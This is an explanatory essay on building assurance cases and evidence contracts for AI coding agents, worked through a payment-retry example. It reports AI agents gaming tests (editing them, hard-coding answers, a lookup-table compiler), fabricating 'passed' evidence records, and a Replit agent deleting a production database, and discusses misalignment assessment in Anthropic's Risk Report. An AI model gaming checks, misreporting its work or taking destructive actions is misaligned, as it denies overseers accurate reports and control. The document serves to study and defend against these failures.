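Recording the status of each requirement is often more useful than recording "86% confident", because the head of payments can see what to do next. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) sorts requirements into those that the evidence has established, those that it addresses but does not establish, and those that nobody has addressed. In the payment case, simultaneous retries would fall into the second group if the only evidence were the test of 10,000 pairs, since the test does not cover every possible timing. The assumption about the card processor would fall into the third.

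### Two checks that fail together

Multiplying probabilities is most misleading when several items of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the shop's agents produce 1,000 changes that each contain a fault. Each change goes through a set of tests written by one agent and a review by another. The tests miss 100 of the faults, or 10%, and so does the review. If the two checks were independent, both would miss 10% of 10% of the faults, or 10 faults.

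But both agents rely on the same design notes. In 60 of the changes, the notes are wrong in a way that hides the fault. They might state that the app keeps its identifier after a restart, when it actually creates a new one. Both checks miss all 60. Each check also misses 40 of the other 940 faults, this time independently. The probability that both miss a fault is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,m^2$$

where $c$ is the share of faults that the shared error hides (0.06) and $m$ is each check's miss rate on the rest (40/940, or about 0.043). The result is about 0.062, so 62 faults get past both checks, six times as many as multiplication predicts.

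| Checks on the 1,000 faulty changes | Missed faults predicted by multiplying | Missed faults in fact |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 100 |
| Two checks that use the notes | 10 | 62 |
| Three checks that use the notes | 1 | 60 |
| Two that use the notes, plus one that does not and misses 30% of faults | 3 | 19 |

A third check of the same kind adds almost nothing, because it also misses the 60 faults that the notes hide. A check that misses 30% of faults is much worse on its own, but it catches most of the remaining faults because it does not depend on the notes. In the payment example, this could be an engineer who restarts the app halfway through a payment and looks at what the app sends.

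Huang analysed 456 recorded runs by a telecom customer-service agent. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 runs as failures. A separate monitor, which raises alarms during a run, flagged 161 of those runs, compared with the 93 expected if the two methods were unrelated. The extra overlap reflects labels that the two methods share, so Huang counts them as one source of evidence. When he combined four methods, 49 runs still had no flags, and he sensibly does not treat this as evidence of compliance.

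Agents can introduce many hidden links of this kind. Britto notes that the code, specification, tests and evaluations may all come from the same family of models, use the same retrieved documents, or repeat the same misreading. Nobody can measure $c$ reliably for a new system, but a reviewer can take any two items of evidence and ask what single mistake would let both pass.

### A plausible conclusion with an inadequate argument

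The same question applies to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's Claude models. Its section on misalignment, where a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend, divides the argument into eight main claims, much as an assurance case does.

One of these is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four subclaims support it, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, the specific training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Two of the subclaims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if they do not share a serious weakness. Anthropic lists a possible shared weakness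 among the section's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave well because they recognise a test, both the record of earlier models and the current assessment could look too good.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

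The reviewers' shared conclusion is enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous the models were in July. But as models become more capable, the reviewers' main reason for agreeing will weaken, and the argument about safeguards and alignment will matter more. Anthropic had already raised its own rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Similarly, if the shop using the payment service has few customers, simultaneous retries may be so rare that the claim about duplicates holds for months without any protection in the code. The claim could then fail during the first big sale, when simultaneous retries become more common.

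The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this by examining its logic.

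METR had much broader access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) draws a stronger lesson from reviews like these, arguing that outside investigators should spend less effort checking structured safety cases and more producing new evidence, because AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, also wants investigators to publish as much of this evidence as possible so that readers can judge the investigators too. This is convincing for the risk of losing control of AI, which has no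 settled methods of measurement. It applies less to duplicate payments, which are easy to define and count, so claims about them can be precise from the start.

### Building cases when the code changes daily

Assurance cases have traditionally been slow and expensive. Consultancy fees alone for "Nimrod Safety Case 2" exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Anthropic's report covers about six months and runs to 186 pages. A software team that merges thirty changes a day could not do this for every change. Even ten minutes of human attention per change would take five hours a day.

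It is more practical to write one case for the payment service and update it than to write a new case for every change, because most changes affect only a small part of the argument. For example, rewording a confirmation email affects none of it, while changing how the app creates identifiers affects the claim that every retry carries the same identifier. An agent can find the affected claims, rerun the tests, attach the results and suggest new defeaters. A person can then read only what has changed.

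Some of the work is harder to automate. Britto observes that people still do most of the planning for each change, deciding which claims matter, how strong the support must be, which evidence to reuse and where human judgement is necessary. He proposes automating much of this, but describes his design as a hypothesis that nobody has yet implemented. Even in that design, people would set the system's aims, decide how much risk is acceptable and handle exceptions.

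For the payment service, the head of payments had to decide what counts as a retry. Someone at the shop also has to accept the assumption about the card processor and the cost of refunds if it is wrong. An agent can gather information for both decisions, but it does not bear the loss or answer to the customers. It also has to get the support staff's knowledge from them, at least until somebody writes it down.

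Language models may make the old problem of padded safety cases worse. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded them to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". An agent can produce 200 pages in minutes at almost no cost, but people still have to read them. The head of payments could limit the main argument to one page, with open doubts and unsupported assumptions at the top, and require no case for changes that cannot affect a payment.

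## Evidence contracts: agreeing in advance what must be shown

Even a one-page argument can mislead if its author chooses the claims after seeing which tests have passed. For the payment change, the author could limit the claim to retries that arrive one after another, the only kind the agent's first test covered. An evidence contract guards against this. It is an agreement, fixed before anyone judges the work, on which claims the evidence must support and what counts as evidence for each.

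### Why the order matters

Existing code influences what people and language models think it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, for programs, some of which were faulty. Sometimes a faulty program satisfied its specification, so a proof tool would certify the faulty program. This happened more often because the faulty code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak.

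A team under pressure can do the same thing deliberately. If the test of simultaneous retries fails, the team can relabel such retries as a known limitation and merge the change anyway. Koch therefore freezes the requirements, acceptance criteria and policy before verification starts. Lessons from a failure can change the rules for later work, after a review and a trial on fresh cases, but they cannot weaken the rules for the current change.

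Agents also supply more evidence when asked for it in advance. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, gave two Claude models ten small programming tasks in a total of 64 runs. Some runs started from an ordinary request, others from a contract that listed the allowed files, the expected tests and the evidence to return. Three AI reviewers, who did not know which kind of run they were rating, rated the evidence higher under the contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Agents listed known limitations in 80% of the reports written under a contract and in none of the ordinary ones. All four runs that used a template requiring a section on remaining risks included one, and no other run did.

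All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contracts did not improve the code, and the study cannot show whether the extra evidence helps reviewers find faults. The reports written under a contract were also more than twice as long, and AI reviewers may have rewarded the length. Runs with a contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 38% longer, which is a modest overhead for a change to a payment service.

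### What a contract contains

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a document called a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could show to be false, and the required evidence, with methods and thresholds. It records anything the specification leaves unclear as an open question. An agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before any code is written.

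One of their examples is a document storage service that must let users read only their own documents. One guarantee is that no request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a search or an export. The required evidence includes a set of deliberately broken permission checks, all of which the tests must catch. The open question is whether an administrator may read everything. An agent that guessed the answer would be making a product decision without telling anyone.

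Their second illustration is the payment requirement. The verdict in the accompanying sample report is to block the change, because a retry after a timeout stored two transactions. The report also lists simultaneous retries across several copies of the service as "not verified", so the person deciding on the release can see that gap as well as the failure.

A contract plausibly grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so a person could still read it when the code has become too long to review. Sion and April have not tested this, because in their experiment nobody wrote a contract and the verifying agents received the specification directly. Agents working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs, but none of them asked about administrators. An agent's list of open questions is therefore a useful start, but someone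 who knows the business has to add to it.

### The contract for the payment change

Suppose the head of payments starts again from her original request, this time with the support staff who refund duplicate charges. Together they write:

```
REQUIREMENT   Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.
SCOPE         A retry is any repeat of a payment request by the
              shop's app. A customer who places the order again
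              is making a new payment.
```

GUARANTEE 1   Retries that arrive one after another leave at most
              one transaction.
  Evidence    Tests with delays from one second to seven days.

Guarantee 2 is that retries that arrive together leave at most one transaction. The evidence required is a test that runs 10,000 simultaneous pairs without a duplicate. The same test must find duplicates when someone switches off the protection against them.

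GUARANTEE 3   Guarantees 1 and 2 hold when the app restarts or a
              backup database takes over during a payment.
  Evidence    Tests that force each of these events.

GUARANTEE 4   A valid payment goes through, and two separate orders
              for the same amount create two transactions.
  Evidence    The existing payment tests, plus one for equal amounts.

The contract assumes that the card processor creates at most one transaction for each charge request. The required evidence is the processor's documentation and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

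OPEN          If a retry asks for a different amount, should the
              service refuse it or return the earlier result?

APPROVAL      Head of payments, before the agent starts work.
```

The contract does not mention identifiers or uniqueness rules, so the agent can choose its own design. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a review step that would suit such a contract. Before anyone uses a contract, an independent reviewer checks that it follows the original requirements, that its outcomes can be observed from outside the program, and that it leaves implementation choices open. The reasoning about identifiers still belongs in the assurance case, which explains why the chosen design meets the guarantees.

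The second half of the evidence for Guarantee 2 confirms that the simultaneous attempts actually collide. The head of payments knows about simultaneous retries because the first attempt at the change exposed them. A team without that experience could easily have left out Guarantee 2.

### What each source of evidence can establish

Even with a good contract, someone could offer the wrong kind of evidence, such as a test record in which the change is marked "approved for release". Koch therefore gives every source of evidence a profile, a list of the properties it can establish, and keeps the profiles where the agent cannot edit them. A test runner's profile does not include human authority, and an AI review cannot establish that the reviewer belongs to a separate organisation.

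The trusted properties of an evidence item $e$ are those that it claims and that its source may establish:

$$\text{Trusted}(e) = \text{Claimed}(e) \cap \text{Profile}(\text{source of } e)$$

A claim $c$ is supported if the passing items offered for it cover everything it requires,

$$\text{Required}(c) \subseteq \bigcup_{e \text{ passes}} \text{Trusted}(e)$$

and if no item offered for it reports a failure or an error.

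For example, the claim that the payment change is acceptable to merge might require a test of simultaneous retries, no packages with known security flaws, and a person's acceptance of the remaining risk.

| Evidence item | What it claims | What its source may establish | Trusted properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | Retries tested, risk accepted | Retries tested | Retries tested |
| Security scan | No known flaws in packages | No known flaws in packages, no exposed passwords | No known flaws in packages |
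| Approval by the head of payments | Risk accepted | Risk accepted | Risk accepted |

Together the three items cover all three properties, so the claim is supported. Without the approval, it would be unsupported. The test run is also listed as evidence that someone has accepted the risk, but that doesn't count because it is outside the test run's profile. Koch's strict version rejects the whole test run for this, so the shop would have to submit a corrected record.

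Suppose a second test run on the same commit finds one duplicate among its 10,000 pairs. The trusted properties still cover everything, but the failure contradicts the claim, so the claim loses its support. This rule stops an agent from rerunning an unreliable test until it passes. But it also lets one false alarm block the merge, so a team needs a way to investigate a faulty result and dismiss it on the record, or people will be tempted to delete failures.

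A profile limits the kind of property a source can establish but does not measure the quality of a particular result. If a profile allows a test runner to establish "retries tested", a weak test counts as much as a thorough one. The thresholds in the contract have to separate the two.

The design has not been evaluated in the field. Koch's reference code passes its own tests, which shows only that a program can apply the rules consistently. He proposes a study comparing the approach with ordinary review on escaped defects, delivery time and reviewer effort.

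Some benchmarks already grade agents by similar rules. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) uses an AI model to judge agents that build web interfaces. The judge must support any verdict about behaviour with evidence from running the page, and may rely on source code alone only for criteria marked as checkable that way. *Veritas* (2026) generates checkers for agents' work, and gives a comparison of the system before and after the task priority over the agent's own account. For the payment service, this would mean trusting a list of stored transactions over the agent's summary. These benchmarks suggest that such rules are practical to apply, but they don't show that the rules prevent faults in real projects.

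### Judging evidence property by property

Another common mistake is to assume that a log or signed record is sufficient because it exists. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. The public record shows what the agent did, but not which policy or permission covered the deletion. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this mistake the "container fallacy". The paper's model instead assesses eight properties of a decision separately.

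Suppose an auditor asks about the merge of the payment change, and the shop has kept only the agent's session log.

| Property | The auditor's question | What the session log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who merged the change? | The agent ran the merge command |
| Principal authority | Who allowed it to? | Who made the request, but not whether she could authorise a merge |
| Action boundary | What could the agent do, and what did it do? | Only what it did |
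| Policy basis | Which rules applied? | Nothing, because the merge rules are stored elsewhere |
| Decision basis | What was the decision based on? | The test results, but not the model's internal reasoning |
| Data and resources | What did the agent read or change? | The files it opened and edited |
| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, instructions and tools were in use? | The model's name |
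| Verification strength | How far can anyone check these answers? | Little, because nobody signed the log |

The model sorts each answer into one of five categories: fully available, partly available, impossible to recover, hidden inside the AI model, or contradictory. It also rates an organisation's evidence on five levels. At the lowest level, people assemble evidence by hand over days or weeks after a challenge. At the highest, the organisation continuously monitors whether its evidence is sufficient. The weakest property the auditor's questions depend on sets the overall level, so excellent records of who acted cannot make up for missing records of who gave permission.

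Solozobov also calculates a completeness score, which is less convincing. He used public reports to reconstruct the Replit deletion and two other incidents in which agents ran destructive commands, and each scored 57%. The score gives full credit for the model's hidden reasoning, on the grounds that a record of the agent's permissions and inputs can stand in for it. But the record of permissions was missing too in these incidents, and without that credit each would score 43%. Public reports may also omit records the companies kept, so neither figure measures what an internal investigation could find.

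*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures the container fallacy using 64 synthetic cases that cover eight kinds of record. Eight cases have complete evidence, and the other 56 have something removed or a contradiction added. The paper then applies simple rules for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

| Rule | Cases accepted | Accepted wrongly | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
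| Accept if a trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Accept if a record has the right format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Accept if a ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Accept if four standard documents all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Accept if the record passes a validator for its kind | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Accept if every property is sufficient | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The 75% depends on how Solozobov built the cases. Six of the seven ways of damaging the evidence left a trace in place, so a rule that checks only whether a trace exists was bound to accept all 48 of those cases. The figure is not an estimate of how often real audits make this mistake.

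Checking every property led to the same decisions as the two stricter rules in the table. Its advantage should be identifying what is missing, but it classified only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly and was right only a quarter of the time on the action boundary. The benchmark therefore supports the warning about traces much better than it supports this scoring program. The eight questions are probably more useful to the shop than the score.

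### The cheapest evidence that is enough

A service that has existed for years accumulates thousands of test results, scans and proofs. Rechecking all of them for every change is wasteful, but leaving out the wrong one can remove the support for a claim. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) treats the choice of what to recheck as an optimisation problem. Obligations are the properties that a change must preserve, and an assurance envelope is the set of existing evidence that establishes all of them with the least rechecking work.

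Some conclusions need several premises together. In the payment example:

- A: every retry carries the same identifier as the first attempt.
- B: the service sends at most one charge request per identifier.
- C: a retry never leads to a second charge request.

A and B together give C, but neither is enough alone. If A fails, each retry looks like a new payment, and if B fails, the service can charge twice for one identifier. Suppose the test for A takes 3 minutes, the test for B takes 20, and the shop also has a formal proof of C that takes 30 minutes to recheck. The two tests are the quickest sufficient set of evidence, at 23 minutes in total.

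A program can check any selection $S$ by listing everything its items show directly, adding the conclusion of each rule whose premises are all on the list, and repeating until nothing new appears. If $Cn(S)$ is the final list and $R$ is the set of obligations, the problem is

$$\min_S \; \text{Cost}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \subseteq Cn(S)$$

Goswami compared this with a method that treats joint premises as separate, so that "A and B together give C" becomes "A gives C" and "B gives C". In the payment example, the faulty method would select the 3-minute test for A, drop the test for B and report that C was covered. Across the study's synthetic graphs, it gave false coverage in 135 of 267 evaluations. That rate follows from how the graphs were constructed, because the method failed in every evaluation from the four families of graphs with necessary joint premises and in none of the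 other 132. The error's frequency in ordinary software is unknown.

The correct method can also find that no sufficient set of evidence exists. In one small Rust program, the evidence covered individual steps, but a check of longer sequences of events had failed. A task that depended on those sequences therefore had no envelope, however much other evidence was available. In another example, a new requirement for a version of Pong was that the horizontal part of the ball's speed be at least half of the total. Before the repair, the ratio was 0.481, yet all 21 existing tests passed. Their results were still valid, but none of the tests checked the new requirement.

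The cheapest set has two disadvantages that matter for payments. It contains no spare evidence, so if the test for B is faulty, nothing else supports C. Also, Goswami's rules only add conclusions, so a failed test cannot cancel a passed one. If one run of the test for B passed and another failed, the optimiser could select the passing run and ignore the failing one. A team should therefore apply Koch's rule about contradictions to all the evidence, not only the selected part, and pay for a second line of support where a mistake would be expensive.

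Goswami supplied the obligations and rules by hand and did not test whether agents work better with an envelope. He also warns that people may mistake a sufficient envelope for a guarantee of correctness. If nobody lists "valid payments go through" as an obligation, the optimiser will not search for evidence of it.

### When the contract is wrong

All of these methods assume that the contract, or the list of obligations, is right. Koch explicitly excludes incorrect requirements from the threats his design addresses. This assumption is the basis of the strongest objection to evidence contracts, because careful evidence for the wrong claim can make people more confident in a mistake.

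*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes coding agents that wrote security software together with machine-checked proofs, including an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same misreading of the standard. Tests with known correct answers for the larger versions exposed the fault, because those answers did not come from the agent's reading of the standard.

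A specification can also be so weak that satisfying it shows little. A proof tool in *Spec-Harness* (2026) accepted an empty specification, since every program satisfies it. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but it required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another model's specification was too strict and rejected correct solutions. Specifications written by experts can have gaps too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs in Lean, found missing constraints in a benchmark's own reference specifications as well as in those that Claude had written.

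*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to test a specification before any code exists. A sound specification accepts correct outcomes, and a complete one rejects incorrect outcomes. Someone writes a few examples of correct and incorrect outcomes and checks which ones the specification accepts. Experts had rated as "strong" one specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require the result to include all the common elements, so an empty list always satisfied it.

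The head of payments can check her contract in the same way.

| Outcome | Correct? | Her original sentence alone | The full contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at one payment, one transaction | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Two attempts at one payment, two transactions | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Two attempts at one valid payment, no transaction | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Two separate orders for the same amount, one transaction | No | Accepts | Rejects |

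The check shows that the original sentence wrongly accepts two of the four outcomes, before the agent has written anything. But it covers only the outcomes that someone thinks of. As Lahiri points out, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification captures what they wanted.

Software can make it easier to ask the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs for which their results differ and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method suits a contract well. If one candidate keeps the identifier when the app restarts and another creates a new one, the system could ask: "A customer reopens the app and it sends the payment again.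 Should the shop charge once or twice?" The head of payments can answer that without reading any code.

The objection shows that a contract itself needs testing, but it is not a reason to work without one. A misunderstanding about retries would exist with or without a contract, and it is easier to find in a page of guarantees than in a long conversation with an agent and several thousand lines of code.

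If a frozen contract turns out to be wrong halfway through the work, the agent may have to build the wrong thing or fail a check that it should pass. The head of payments then needs to approve a new version openly, with the reason for the change, and have the evidence judged again under the new terms. The same applies after release. Sion and April would turn any incident that contradicts an assumption into a new guarantee or an open question. For example, if the card processor ever charges twice for a single request, the shop can no longer rely on the processor's documentation, and the contract should require a daily comparison of charges with orders.

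## Who produces the evidence: the agent's own tests and independent checks

The contract for the payment change requires several tests, and the easiest way to get them is to have the coding agent write them. Those tests help the agent find mistakes as it works, but they are weaker as evidence for a merge because the agent decides both what the code does and how strictly to test it. Sion and April describe three ways this can go wrong.

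An agent can try to pass the tests instead of fulfilling the request. For example, an agent that must keep working until the test of 10,000 simultaneous pairs passes could fix the service, or it could add a short pause between the two attempts in each pair so that they never collide.

An agent can also build the same misreading of a requirement into both the code and the tests. For example, it might take "retry" to mean a repeat within an hour, then write a service that deletes each identifier after an hour and tests that wait at most thirty minutes. The tests pass, but the service still charges the customer twice when a phone reconnects and retries the next morning.

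Even when the code is correct, the tests may leave part of its behaviour unchecked. If another agent breaks that part three months after the merge, the tests will still pass.

### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far test results can overstate finished work. They set coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a visible set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

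$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two was 21 percentage points where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points where it had more than 25,000.

An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned answers the agent had obtained from an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the candidate with the higher score on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

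Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but their own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. An honest agent that found the combinations too hard would leave the same gap, so the gap doesn't measure how often agents cheat. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, so a perfect visible score can be weak evidence that software works. When the visible tests included feature combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler, so showing agents more tests did not reliably narrow it.

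*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates deliberate shortcuts by giving agents tasks that cannot be completed honestly. It alters the tests to contradict the written request and tells agents to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of realistic tasks spanning many files, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, or returned objects programmed to count as equal to anything.

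These rates come from 2025 models, and current models may behave quite differently. The findings about countermeasures will probably stay valid longer. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved ordinary performance, but it didn't stop other forms of cheating. Letting agents hand a contradictory task to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

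The shop could combine these measures by letting the agent run most of the contract's tests but not change them, keeping a few hidden until the end, and giving the agent a way to report a test that contradicts the contract.

### Results that no test produced

All of this assumes that somebody ran the tests. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks every change to a project's requirements, design and evidence before saving it. While agents were building the system, one submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested and gave "governance-audit" as the source of the result. The paper reports 78 incidents of fabricated evidence in all.

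A false record of this kind is more dangerous than an unsupported sentence in a final report because it looks like the output of a test, whereas a reader can recognise the sentence as the agent's own account. Requiring evidence also gives an agent a reason to invent it if that is quicker than testing.

Gorinevski's remedy has three parts. The system accepts results only from registered sources, such as the build pipeline. It computes a hash of the test files itself, so the agent cannot supply one. And a single tool runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the result, so the agent has no chance to substitute its own. The third part matters most because, without it, an agent could type the name of a registered source into a record, and a hash of the test files does not show that anyone ran the tests.

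The remedy depends on a test runner that reports results accurately and a central program that hasn't been compromised, as Gorinevski acknowledges. It also doesn't check the quality of the tests, so an agent that writes an empty test and asks the system to run it will get a genuine "passed". The evidence comes from one organisation's use of its own system, and the paper does not compare fabrication rates before and after the change. Still, the shop can easily adopt the principle by letting its agent request test runs but allowing only the build server to record the results.

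### An experiment with separate verifiers

Even when test results are genuine, someone has to decide what to test. Sion and April compared a builder's own tests with those of a separate agent. They registered their two main hypotheses and their analysis in advance. They used three small Python services, one of which they wrote themselves, for documents and payments. Two outside models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the other two, for room bookings and equipment loans. Each service came with a specification, a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults. The 46 faults across the three services were small edits to the reference programs that the visible tests missed and a hidden suite caught.

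In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the builder. It received the specification and the visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to revise them. A verifier using the same model then started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, and the researchers froze these before letting it read the code and add more. When a test failed, the builder received the input, the result and the guarantee that had failed, but never saw the test itself, so it could not tailor the code to it. The researchers did five runs for each service and repeated the verification with GPT-5.5, a model from another provider.

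They then ran each set of tests against the seeded faults.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh verifier, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh verifier, with the code in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh verifier, both stages | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
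| Other provider's verifier, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The main comparison is between the builder's 85.1% and the 95.4% of the fresh verifier using both stages. For 34 of the 46 faults, the two did equally well. Of the other 12, the verifier did better on 11 and the builder on one. If each of the 12 had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

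$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 12)}{2^{12}} = \frac{26}{4096} \approx 0.006$$

The p-value is 0.006 after the Holm correction, which reduces the risk of a false positive when several hypotheses are tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is based on only 12 faults, and the equipment loans service showed no difference.

One of the faults could also occur in the online shop. The specification tied each payment identifier to the user. The builder's code did this correctly in every run, but its tests never checked it. The faulty version tied the identifier to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again before retrying could pay twice. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in the paging of search results, while the fresh verifier caught them in 6 of 10 opportunities. In all five runs on this service, the verifier also asked whether an empty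 identifier was valid, which the builder never did.

The verifier had advantages besides the fresh context that Sion and April credit. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per run, and it received altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could write better tests. The builder had no such help. A builder given the same token budget and feedback might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment cannot show how much.

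GPT-5.5, the verifier from the other provider, caught fewer faults than the fresh Claude verifier and did not do better on any single fault. Because this comparison involves only one pair of models, it cannot separate the effect of changing provider from the effect of using a weaker tester. The result is a reason not to assume that a second provider helps, but it does not show that one never will.

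The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs. The study therefore measured whether tests would detect a fault that someone introduced, such as a mistake in a later change. It could not measure whether a verifier stops an agent's own faulty work, because there was none. The builder also did not game the tests or misread the specification, so the experiment did not test how well a fresh verifier handles either problem.

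### One wrong test can block a good change

The same study shows a risk in letting an agent's tests decide a merge automatically. If every test had to pass, the fresh verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test runner, which could not run tests that take inputs from a list and recorded them as failures. A builder exposed the defect when it rejected the complaints and correctly explained why they were wrong.

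With the defect fixed, the verifier's tests still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. A small error rate adds up when any failure is enough to block. If each of $n$ tests has an independent chance $q$ of being wrong, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks a correct program is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

For 100 tests and $q = 0.007$, this is about 50%. After the researchers removed every test that failed on the reference program, only two blocks remained. A shop has no reference program for a new feature, so 8 in 15 is closer to what it should expect. The builder's objection is a useful place to start when the shop investigates a disputed test.

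### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would predict. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. Engineers had hoped that such programs would fail on different inputs, which would have made a majority vote among them extremely reliable.

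Different students made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied from each other. Coding agents have more in common than those students did. Two sessions of one model share all their training, and models from different providers have learned from much of the same public code. If simultaneous retries are hard to reason about, a second agent is more likely to miss them in the cases where the first one did.

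Sion and April's results suggest that a second agent can still be worth using. The shop could find out how much the two checks overlap by planting a few known faults in the payment service and counting how many get past both.

### Independence in safety standards

Safety standards have long required some separation between building and checking. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the product and did not develop it. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check and how. Financial independence means the developers do not control the budget for checking.

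Sion and April adapt these kinds of independence to agents. A technically independent verifier does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. A managerially independent one does not depend on the builder's software to start, configure or stop it. They replace financial independence with a condition on incentives, which is that nobody rewards the verifier for approving the change. Many coding tools fail the managerial condition because the coding agent calls the reviewing agent, writes its instructions and decides when the review is finished.

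DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires more independence for software whose failure would be more dangerous. For verification, independence means that someone other than an item's developer, or a tool in that person's place, checks the item. Software whose failure could destroy an aircraft must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence, while software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26, two of them with independence.

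The team then needs grounds for trusting the tool. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool, or show that it does its job reliably enough for a particular project. Qualification is necessary when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that produce part of the aircraft's software, because they can introduce a fault. Tools that only check can at worst miss a fault, so their requirements are lighter.

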